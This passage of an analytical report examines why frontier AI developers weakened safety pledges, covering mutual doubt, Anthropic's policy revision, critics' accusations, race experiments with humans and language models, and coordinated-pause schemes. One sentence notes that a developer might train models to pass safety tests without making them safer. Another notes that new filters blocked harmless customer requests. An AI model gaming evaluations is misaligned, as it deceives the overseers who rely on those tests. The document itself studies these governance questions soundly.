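Almost everyone who takes part in the debate therefore has some motive to spread doubt, so a motive is very weak evidence that a particular person is doing so. Someone who says publicly that a company will drop its pledge as soon as keeping it becomes expensive could be doing any of at least four different things.

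| Act | What the speaker believes | How the speaker reached the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | The claim is true | By weighing the evidence fairly |
| Mistaken suspicion | The claim is true, but it is not | By misreading the evidence |
| Self-serving suspicion | The claim is true, partly because that is convenient | By accepting evidence that the speaker would have rejected if it had pointed the other way |
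| Deliberate planting | The claim is false, or its truth does not matter | By choosing it for its effect on others |

In the rumour example, developers respond to what they believe, so the same number of pledges fail whether or not the speaker is honest. Honest criticism can therefore end cooperation too, but a developer that responds to a false claim gives up its pledge for nothing, rather than to protect itself from a real danger.

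Self-serving suspicion is especially hard to identify because the speaker is not lying. A chief executive whose company would profit from racing may sincerely come to believe that a rival's pledge is worthless.

### Accusations of insincerity

The most common accusation against companies that ask for safety rules is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller competitors. In 2023, Amodei asked a Senate committee to create a testing and auditing regime for AI, and opponents have suspected his motives ever since.

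In late 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that officials in the Biden administration had told him AI would be a business for two or three big companies working closely with the government. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived the story to cast doubt on Amodei's call for a slowdown. The story is Andreessen's account of private meetings. Even if it is accurate, it is about what officials wanted and does not show whether any developer's pledge was sincere.

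David Sacks, who served as the White House's AI czar, has repeatedly made the accusation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article partisan in his favour, collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that Anthropic presented the most sensational version of legitimate concerns and that "there is an agenda here". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed industry-funded testing body, which he said both Hassabis and Amodei supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would delay every new model.

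Evidence about the risks can show whether Anthropic exaggerates them, and the design of a testing body can show whether it would cause delays. Neither can settle whether Anthropic has a hidden agenda, because a company could exaggerate a danger out of sincere fear or describe it accurately for profit.

More accusations followed Amodei's essay in September 2026. Vice President JD Vance said it was "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the rules would burden new companies much more than established ones, though it accepted that Amodei might have some good intentions.

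The same article alleged that the outside evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. It said that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reported that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the article, Anthropic had hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Financial records and contracts could confirm or refute much of this. If the allegations are true, rivals would have a reason to want evaluators that Anthropic had not chosen, whatever Amodei's motives were.

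Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised an objection that would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

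### How the companies have answered

Amodei's two essays answer some of these accusations. In the September essay, he argued that regulation covering all the leading American AI companies was the most effective way to slow the race, because it would also bind those that refused to cooperate voluntarily. Such rules would bind Anthropic too, although a large company can bear that burden more easily than a small one.

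In September, TechRadar objected that no company supporting the slowdown had named a model it would delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also proposed giving the government power to block unsafe models, and suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

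A delay to pretraining puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another essay. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic itself announced the delay. The waiting period is ambiguous too, because it would slow the leading company's most advanced work but could also protect that company's lead by slowing everyone else.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. It would be difficult to get so many people at competing companies to fake a shared fear, which counts against the charge of a corporate plot. However, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, so it was not entirely independent of the companies' leaders.

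Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Vance, who questioned the AI companies' sincerity, faces similar suspicion himself. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, describes his partial scepticism about AI as an act that other Republicans could copy.

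### Claims about China

Another way to create doubt is to say that foreign developers will race no matter what American companies do. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sacks said of the proposed testing body, "China's gonna win if we do this."

These claims are about what would happen if the United States slowed down and China did not. They do not show that Chinese developers would refuse a joint slowdown. In the models' terms, the claims are about exposure, which can be high for a developer in either country, whereas refusing a joint slowdown would mean that Chinese developers are racing types. A listener who confuses high exposure with being a racing type will conclude that there is no point in offering China an agreement, and without an offer nobody can learn whether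 China would accept.

Supporters of a slowdown also contribute to this doubt. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Homeland Security Newswire reports that his September plan included strict limits on exports of AI chips. He may have good reasons for both. But a Chinese developer could reasonably read them as a sign that American companies want to stay ahead during any pause. If the developer then prepared to race, that would seem to confirm American suspicions.

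Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. Evidence about those models can help measure how much America would risk by slowing down alone, but it is little help in predicting how Chinese companies would respond to an agreement they could verify.

### What would prove intent?

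Showing that someone planted a doubt deliberately would require evidence of what they believed at the time. The strongest evidence would be private messages in which they admitted that a rival's pledge was sincere, or a plan to discredit it regardless of the facts. Secret payments to apparently independent critics would show an organised campaign, although a paid critic may still believe the criticism. A company would also look suspicious if it publicly called a rival's pledge worthless while basing its own business plans on the rival keeping it.

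Benefit and timing are much weaker evidence. Quartz noted that an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI came out on the same day as a Claude update, and called the timing "marketing-grade" while accepting that the argument might be sincere. But a company that releases updates constantly will often publish a warning near one by chance.

The same standard applies to the accusation that a pledge is insincere. An internal plan to abandon the pledge once it had won over customers or regulators would be stronger evidence than a later decision to weaken it, which a sincere developer might also make after changing its mind. By this standard, the public statements described here do not prove that Anthropic's calls for safety are a scheme to hurt competitors, or that Sacks, Vance or anyone else attacked those calls without believing what they said.

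A company can abuse the idea of planted doubt by dismissing its critics as rivals' agents or enemies of safety. This would protect the pledges that most deserve suspicion, such as those that have no clear thresholds or that the company can rewrite whenever they become inconvenient. Critics would also have less reason to look for evidence if they expected people to discuss only their motives.

Ignoring a true warning can also hurt other developers. In the rumour example, suppose that the extra 10% really will drop their pledges, but everyone dismisses the warning as a smear. Then 40% drop, although developers expect only 33% to. A developer with a cost of 3.5 keeps its pledge, though it would have done better to drop it. Regulators could make a more serious mistake if they delayed a law because they trusted a pledge that no longer constrained developers.

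A self-interested critic can be right. TechRadar complained that no company had named a model it would delay, and anyone could check that claim about the companies' conduct without knowing why the writer had made it. Anthropic's later announcement of a delay was a relevant answer, whereas an attack on the writer's motives would not have been, even if those motives had been bad.

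## Does mutual doubt explain why the pledges weakened?

Mutual doubt explains why a developer weakened its pledge if it would have kept the pledge had it trusted its rivals more. Five other explanations could account for the same change. The developer may be in a plain prisoner's dilemma, where it would drop its pledge even if it were sure that its rivals would keep theirs. It may never have meant to keep the pledge. It may have meant to, but found that its danger thresholds were unworkable, or given in to pressure from politicians, investors and customers. Or it may fear falling behind a rival whose intentions it fully understands.

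The table shows how a developer would behave if each explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | When it weakens its pledge | How it refers to rivals | How it responds to a rival's reassurance | What it does when the pledge first becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual doubt | When rivals start to look less reliable | Asks for proof that they will hold back | Restores the pledge if the reassurance is believable | Keeps the pledge only if it trusts its rivals enough |
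| Prisoner's dilemma | As soon as keeping it requires a real sacrifice | Calls for rules that bind everyone | Races anyway | Drops the pledge, whatever rivals do |
| Insincerity | Shortly before it would require a real sacrifice | Uses them as an excuse if convenient | Finds another excuse | Rewrites or breaks the pledge |
| Unworkable thresholds | After tests give unclear results | Has little reason to mention them | Changes nothing, because the tests are still unclear | Keeps the parts that work and rewrites the rest |
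| Political and commercial pressure | After a change of government, or when investors or customers push | Mentions competition and the lack of regulation | Changes little unless the pressure eases | Gives way where money or political favour is at stake |
| Fear of falling behind | When a rival gains ground | Stresses their speed, not their honesty | Waits until the rival actually slows down | Keeps the pledge while it is comfortably ahead |

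Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart. An insincere developer and one in a prisoner's dilemma both abandon a burdensome pledge. They may differ only in what they intended when they made it.

### How version 3.0 fits the predictions

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but people inside the company had been working on the change for about a year. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who knew of discussions about a similar policy as early as January 2025. OpenAI did not adopt its clause about rivals until April 2025, so the clause cannot have started the process. Karnofsky does not point to any other act by a rival that started it. This counts only slightly against mutual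 doubt, because doubt can end cooperation without a breach.

The pledge had first demanded a lot of work in May 2025, when unclear results from tests of biological risk led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, this involved many departments, and included dealing with customers whose harmless requests the new filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without something like the policy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and Anthropic did put a revised version into effect that same month. Still, a company that was insincere about its pledge would probably have done less to protect its models.

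The next safeguards would have required a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that protecting the weights from state hackers by then would require pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as slow. Anthropic therefore kept its pledge when that required a moderate sacrifice and rewrote it before it required an extreme one. A developer can face the payoffs of the assurance game when the sacrifice is moderate and those of the prisoner's dilemma when it is extreme.

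Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Williams and Freund read the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. Unworkable thresholds do not explain this emphasis on rivals. If tests give unclear results, a company needs better tests or a wider safety margin, but it has no obvious reason to make future safeguards depend on whether its rivals adopt them.

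Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risks, the company was committed to doing as well or better. A developer of the conditional type would say this, but so might an insincere one that never expected its rivals to meet the condition.

### Doubt about rivals or knowledge about them?

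A developer can expect its rivals to race without suspecting any of them of lying, because some may not have promised to pause. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals, any one of which could spoil a pause. Three have promised to pause, and Anthropic is 95% sure of each. The fourth has promised nothing, and Anthropic sees a 10% chance that it would pause anyway. The chance that all four pause is then only 9%, mainly because of the missing promise. Complete trust in the first three would raise it to 10%. If the fourth made the same promise and Anthropic was 95% sure of it too, the chance would be 81%, well above the trust threshold of 67% used earlier.

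The real situation in February 2026 was closer to this example than to one of mutual suspicion. OpenAI had stated publicly in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if a rival did not have comparable ones. Some other developers had made much weaker promises or none. So even if Anthropic believed everything its rivals had published, it could conclude that they might carry on while it paused.

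Karnofsky sounds confident about how rivals would behave. He writes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also says he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. In the terms used here, he believes that at least some rivals are racing types, so more trust among the others would make little difference.

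He does say that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have or how capable their internal models are. He gives this as a reason not to promise that Anthropic will pause whenever it lacks evidence that competitors are taking precautions, since the company might then have to stop only because it could not see what they were doing. Doubt about rivals' conduct therefore influenced the new policy, even if doubt about their honesty did not.

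### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky says the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He hoped the policies would push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about the risks.

He thinks a target pushes people hardest when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a runner who finishes a 5-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Protecting models against misuse under ASL-3 turned out to be achievable. The higher levels did not seem achievable, and he says Anthropic had to choose between ambitious attempts that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements that would probably fall short.

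He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop on its own, so there was enormous pressure to find that no model had. He didn't think the pressure had led to any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

Finally, he doubts that pausing alone would have persuaded anyone. He describes a "grey zone", possibly a very wide one, in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. If Anthropic stopped there, he expects it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thinks pausing alone could still be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

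### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics agree that the old policy was unworkable but still say Anthropic broke a promise that others had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state hackers. Mowshowitz also quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, said the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". When a critic disagreed, Hubinger replied that the critic could not have read the policy.

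Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, disputed some of this but agreed that the policy had helped with recruitment, and that many employees had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were.

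Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and that its text allowed for the possibility that rivals would not hold back. METR had recommended an escape clause when it introduced the idea of such policies. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. He also denies that the company can change its commitments whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year. Later revisions were quicker, with versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 taking effect within about three months of version 3.0, although their dates do not show whether they loosened anything.

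Karnofsky is right about the text, but this doesn't fully answer the critics. The escape clause in version 2 covered cases where a rival had already created the danger, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to it. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0 Anthropic may pass a threshold first, even if that adds a lot to the risk. People also can't tell how readily a company will revise a pledge just from knowing that it has the right to. Hubinger himself had thought the commitments had a substantial chance of forcing Anthropic to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

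### Mowshowitz's argument about trust

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's broken promise to pause makes it harder for anyone to trust the company in future, and harder for companies and governments to coordinate. He does not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, and he is glad it announced the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later. But he now treats its commitments as statements of intent, and he expects its example to make others less willing to accept sacrifices for safety. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

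Mowshowitz also sees a pattern of disappointments. Many people once believed that Anthropic had promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did so. He accepts that the company may never have strictly promised this, but repeated disappointments reduce trust quickly. If a rival is 80% confident that Anthropic is a committed type, and thinks a committed developer is half as likely as an opportunist to cause each disappointment, then two disappointments reduce the odds from 4:1 to 1:1. The rival's confidence is then 50%, which is below the trust threshold.

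If Mowshowitz is right, a weakened pledge causes doubt, whether or not doubt helped to weaken it. He also points out that the old pledge did carry a penalty, because people would be angry if Anthropic broke it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is wrong. That would make it easier for a careful developer to correct a badly written pledge. It would also reduce the penalty for any developer that drops a good one, which, in the arms race model, makes a chain of withdrawals more likely.

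### What people do when they fall behind

Two recent experiments are relevant to the fear of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The pairs played the race described earlier, in which unsafe choices are faster and more profitable in each round but build up risk. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, split in a tie, but a winner could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the proportion of its choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

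The experiment did not support either of the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10% group, who chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the regression results agree with the direction given here.)

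The clearest pattern came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. In these, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round by between 1.8 and 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to between 65% and 70%. In a different statistical model, which they had planned, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

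Race position gives the paper its title, but the evidence about it is weaker. In one model, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in a nearly identical model that leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also applies only if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. The coefficients imply that position hardly mattered if only the rival had made an unsafe choice, and that being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking if only the player had. Simpler models that ignore these distinctions show no sign that people took more risks when they were behind.

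In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 of the human records with 420 from seven language models playing the same race. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The researchers also ran races among three to five copies of the same model. They sometimes added an instruction describing the company's head as cautious or keen on risk. The table shows how often two of the models made unsafe choices.

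| Model and instruction | Leading or tied for the lead | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instruction | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, keen on risk | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instruction | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, keen on risk | 99% | 100% (only 18 choices) |

GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place when it had no instruction, but fewer when the instruction favoured risk. Position may not have caused this reversal, because the researchers did not assign positions at random. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players already inclined to take risks tend to end up in the lead. The models may also have misunderstood the race. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

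Neither experiment can show whether doubt about hidden types makes players race, because neither analysis measures what players believed about their rivals, and the race includes no pledges and no disaster that would ruin both sides. After a rival's unsafe choice, a player might race out of distrust, to retaliate or to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han describe one strategy that always chooses unsafe development and another that starts unsafe and then copies its rival's last choice. If players using these two strategies meet, both race in every round, and an observer couldn't tell that one of them would have stopped if the other had.

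The instructions in the language model study come closest to hidden types, and they affected behaviour much more than race position did. Across the seven models tested with a full range of instructions, switching from the most cautious instruction to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. However, an instruction to a language model is a poor stand-in for the motives of a company's leaders.

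### The promises of September 2026

A further test came in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators and OpenAI said it would do the same. If mutual doubt had been holding both companies back, a reassuring step by either should have made the other more willing to show restraint. OpenAI's response fits this prediction, but the promise required so little sacrifice that an opportunist could also have made it.

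Neither promise restored the old pledge to pause, but this is only weak evidence against mutual doubt. A promise to admit evaluators does not yet show what they will find, and a developer that doubted the others would wait for the findings before it gave up anything important.

The restraint that followed seems to have had other causes. The reasons OpenAI gave for its September pause and Anthropic gave for its six-week delay concerned their own models, not greater trust in each other.

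Some of what happened is consistent with the companies' positions in the race. Karnofsky had argued in February that the leader of a race is often the most credible party to offer a draw, and Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic appeared to be winning. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, saw no need for one. But the heads of other trailing companies supported the idea, and a slowdown can also benefit the leader by preserving its advantage.

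The summer's break-ins and the White House's interest in an accord had also changed the situation since February. The companies might have made new promises because they took the danger more seriously or felt more public pressure, even if they trusted each other no more than before.

### How well does each explanation fit?

The best explanation of version 3.0 is that the thresholds were unworkable and Anthropic expected some rivals to race. The problem with thresholds explains why Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it knew how to provide, and abandoned firm promises about the higher levels. Anthropic presented the new version as a way to build on what had worked and improve the rest. Chris Painter of METR similarly took it as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. The expectation about rivals explains why Anthropic made its future safeguards depend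 on theirs, which the problem with thresholds cannot explain.

Fear of falling behind also fits well, if it includes fear of losing a lead. Mowshowitz thought in April that Anthropic was arguably ahead, so it was not trying to catch up. But Anthropic said it would fall behind if it slowed alone, and version 3.0 requires stronger safeguards if the company has a clear lead, even if rivals do not adopt them. Neither doubt about rivals' sincerity nor unclear tests would explain that condition.

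Mutual doubt explains less of the weakening. Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, which is how a conditional type would think. But he was fairly sure that some rivals would race, so doubt about the others mattered little. For the doubt to be mutual, those rivals would also have to be willing to pause if they trusted Anthropic. OpenAI's clause about competitors is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have paused.

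Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but rivals that see another company's pause as an opportunity are behaving much as players in that game would. The prisoner's dilemma fits those rivals better than it fits Anthropic. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would go ahead even if everyone else paused, and Karnofsky says he would not want that, though his word is weak evidence of what the company would do.

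Political pressure probably mattered more to the decision than to its timing. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the conditions for policy and coordination would be. But Karnofsky says it was already well known by February that strong regulation was unlikely. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's leaders had seldom called publicly for restraint, though they now gave its absence as a reason, so they may have helped create the conditions they described. Commercial pressure is harder to assess. A long pause would have been very expensive, but that was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

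Nobody can rule out insincerity, but Anthropic's work on ASL-3 and its long internal debate are evidence against it. Its employees also seem to have meant different things by the same promise. Habryka says that Karnofsky consistently described the policy as less binding than many of his colleagues did. A company like this may have no single intention for outsiders to discover, and its conduct may depend on whose interpretation prevails when the pledge becomes hard to keep.

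### The private evidence that is missing

The most useful evidence would be what Anthropic's directors expected rivals to do. If they thought a joint pause was fairly likely but not quite likely enough to risk stopping, doubt was decisive. If they thought it almost impossible because rivals had never promised anything similar, greater trust would not have saved the pledge. If they planned to continue even with every rival stopped, Anthropic had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

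Drafts of the new policy would help show when its provisions were added. They circulated inside Anthropic for months, although Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before their release. If the clauses about competitors first appeared after a rival's breach or a rival's advance, that would support mutual doubt or fear of falling behind as an explanation. If the first drafts dealt mainly with unclear test results, Karnofsky's account would be stronger. Messages to investors could show whether commercial pressure influenced the wording.

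Records from 2023 could show whether Anthropic's leaders ever expected to carry out a pause. Karnofsky says he has a private document about when pausing alone would be right. If those circumstances could plausibly arise, the document would be some evidence that he takes the possibility seriously, though it would not bind the company.

Outsiders would need similar records from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have explained their changes in much less detail. The most revealing records would show whether any of them considered matching Anthropic's original promise, and whether they decided against it because they doubted Anthropic would keep it.

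## What could stop the loss of commitments or reverse it?

The right remedy depends on why a developer withdrew its commitment. A developer that would pause with its rivals, but won't go first, needs an arrangement in which it doesn't have to. One that would race whatever its rivals did needs different incentives, and one that misjudges its rivals may only need better evidence about them. Unclear safety tests are a separate problem, because developers that can't tell when a model is dangerous won't know when to begin a pause, even if they all want one.

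### Changing who has to go first

A conditional commitment takes effect only when enough others have joined. Suppose five developers have the payoffs of the assurance game, and a pause fails if even one of them keeps racing. A developer that pauses while another is still racing gets nothing. If it instead promises to pause once all five have signed the same promise, it keeps racing until then and gets 2, just as it would without signing. If all five sign, they all pause and get 4 each. Signing is therefore safe, as long as every signer keeps the promise.

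A pledge to pause that binds only if every developer signs works even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A developer that refuses to sign can't gain by racing alone, because its refusal keeps the others racing too. But requiring every signature lets any one developer block the pause. If each of five developers is 80% likely to sign, independently of the rest, there is a 33% chance that all five will and a 74% chance that at least four will. A pause among four might still be worthwhile, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would prefer to be the one that keeps racing.

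Pauses are harder to check than signatures, so even after all five developers have signed, each still has to trust the other four to stop. As the opening example showed, 90% confidence in each is not quite enough. If every developer waits for proof that the others have stopped, nobody stops. The developers could avoid this by admitting inspectors while work continues, then all pausing on the same day once the inspectors confirm that they could detect a breach. They could also pause in small steps, as Kydd's work on building trust suggests.

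AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends conditional promises for measures that would be costly and ineffective if one company acted alone. It adds that the company should explain how others could assure it that they are taking the measure too. Without that explanation, a company could reject any evidence its rivals offered.

Employees could make conditional promises even if their companies did not. A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, asks researchers to promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough employees at every leading developer sign too. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of employers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves open how many signatures to require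 and how long to stop, and suggests surveying researchers first.

A website would keep signatories' names secret until enough people had signed, while publishing the number of signatures at each company without identifying the company. Secrecy matters because signatories could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. But the organisers would have to confirm where each person worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal's author doubts that work email addresses can be authenticated without risk.

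The author argues that the number of signatories would send a strong message even if the walkout never happened, because signing would show a willingness to make a personal sacrifice. However, signing carries little risk while the total is far from the trigger. The proposal would probably also let people revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed, and some might do so just before the walkout began. The least willing workforce could block the whole plan, and Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs.

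### Pausing together after a failed test

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed four versions of a scheme in which all developers pause work when one of them makes a dangerous discovery. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models it has already released, and publishes no related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same. They resume work only after an investigation, once they have met a safety threshold.

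| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

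They found the mutual auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would be best for society and what developers might accept, though they thought the law should eventually require pauses. With an auditor, no developer has to pause first, because all have agreed in advance to stop when the auditor tells them to. The developers also receive the same news from the same source, so each knows the others have heard it.

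Developers could abuse the trigger. A leading developer might fake a failed test to hold its rivals back, and one that was behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend open testing and whistleblower schemes, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams. A developer might also train its models to pass the tests without making them safer, or break its contract and pay the penalty.

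Honest errors do more damage when one failed test stops every developer. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 33%. Alaga and Schuett worry that false alarms might lead people to ignore justified warnings. A stricter trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers, and they leave the choice of threshold to later research. The unclear results of Anthropic's biological tests suggest that the choice would be difficult.

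### Escape clauses and false alarms

An escape clause, which lets a developer resume work if a rival does, limits how long a rival can exploit a developer that has paused, but a mistake about one rival can end the pause for everyone. Suppose five developers watch one another during a joint pause, and each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that any given rival has resumed work. With 20 such judgements a year, the chance of at least one mistake is 33%. The developer that makes the mistake resumes work, which gives the other four a real reason to use their own clauses. Even if all five mean well, the pause has only a 30% chance of lasting three years.

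The developers could agree that nobody may use the clause until two of them have independently detected the same breach. That would reduce the annual chance of a false release to about 1%, but it would weaken their protection against real breaches. If each of the four watchers has a 60% chance of noticing a real breach, requiring two detections instead of one lowers the chance of catching it from 97% to 82%. The rule also helps less if the watchers' errors are not independent, because a false rumour could mislead all four at once.

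A notice period would give an accused developer time to produce evidence in its defence, although a developer that was cheating could use that time to extend its lead. A temporary release from the pledge, which lapsed unless an outside evaluator confirmed the breach, would prevent a mistaken accusation from ending the pause for good. OpenAI's clause instead leaves OpenAI to confirm the breach.

### Making a breach unprofitable

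Penalties change the payoffs, so developers need less trust in each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. In the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, but a developer that chooses it may lose everything.

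The results depend on how likely that loss is. If it is below 33%, both developers do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. If it is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any help. Between these values, both would do better if both were safe, but unsafe strategies spread. In general, if unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, the boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

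The middle range includes both games introduced at the beginning. Ignoring the small profits earned along the way, two safe developers get 1 each, and a safe developer whose rival is unsafe gets nothing. At a 50% risk, two unsafe developers get 0.75 each and a lone unsafe one gets 1.5, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% risk, a lone unsafe developer gets only 0.9, so the race is an assurance game, but with a trust threshold of 82%.

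Before racing, the two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement forms only if both accept it. There are five strategies, which this report gives descriptive names instead of the paper's abbreviations.

| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | How it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Safe partner | Yes | Safely if the other accepts, otherwise unsafely |
| Punisher | Yes | Like a safe partner, but slows down a partner that cheats |
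| Cheat | Yes | Unsafely |
| Open racer | No | Unsafely |
| Safe outsider | No | Safely |

Open racers dominate when the risk is low, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and safe outsiders when the risk is higher. Punishers do well because they race against anyone who refuses the agreement, so open racers can't exploit them. In the main example, they also cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of safe development. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher stays ahead. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and some cheats survive.

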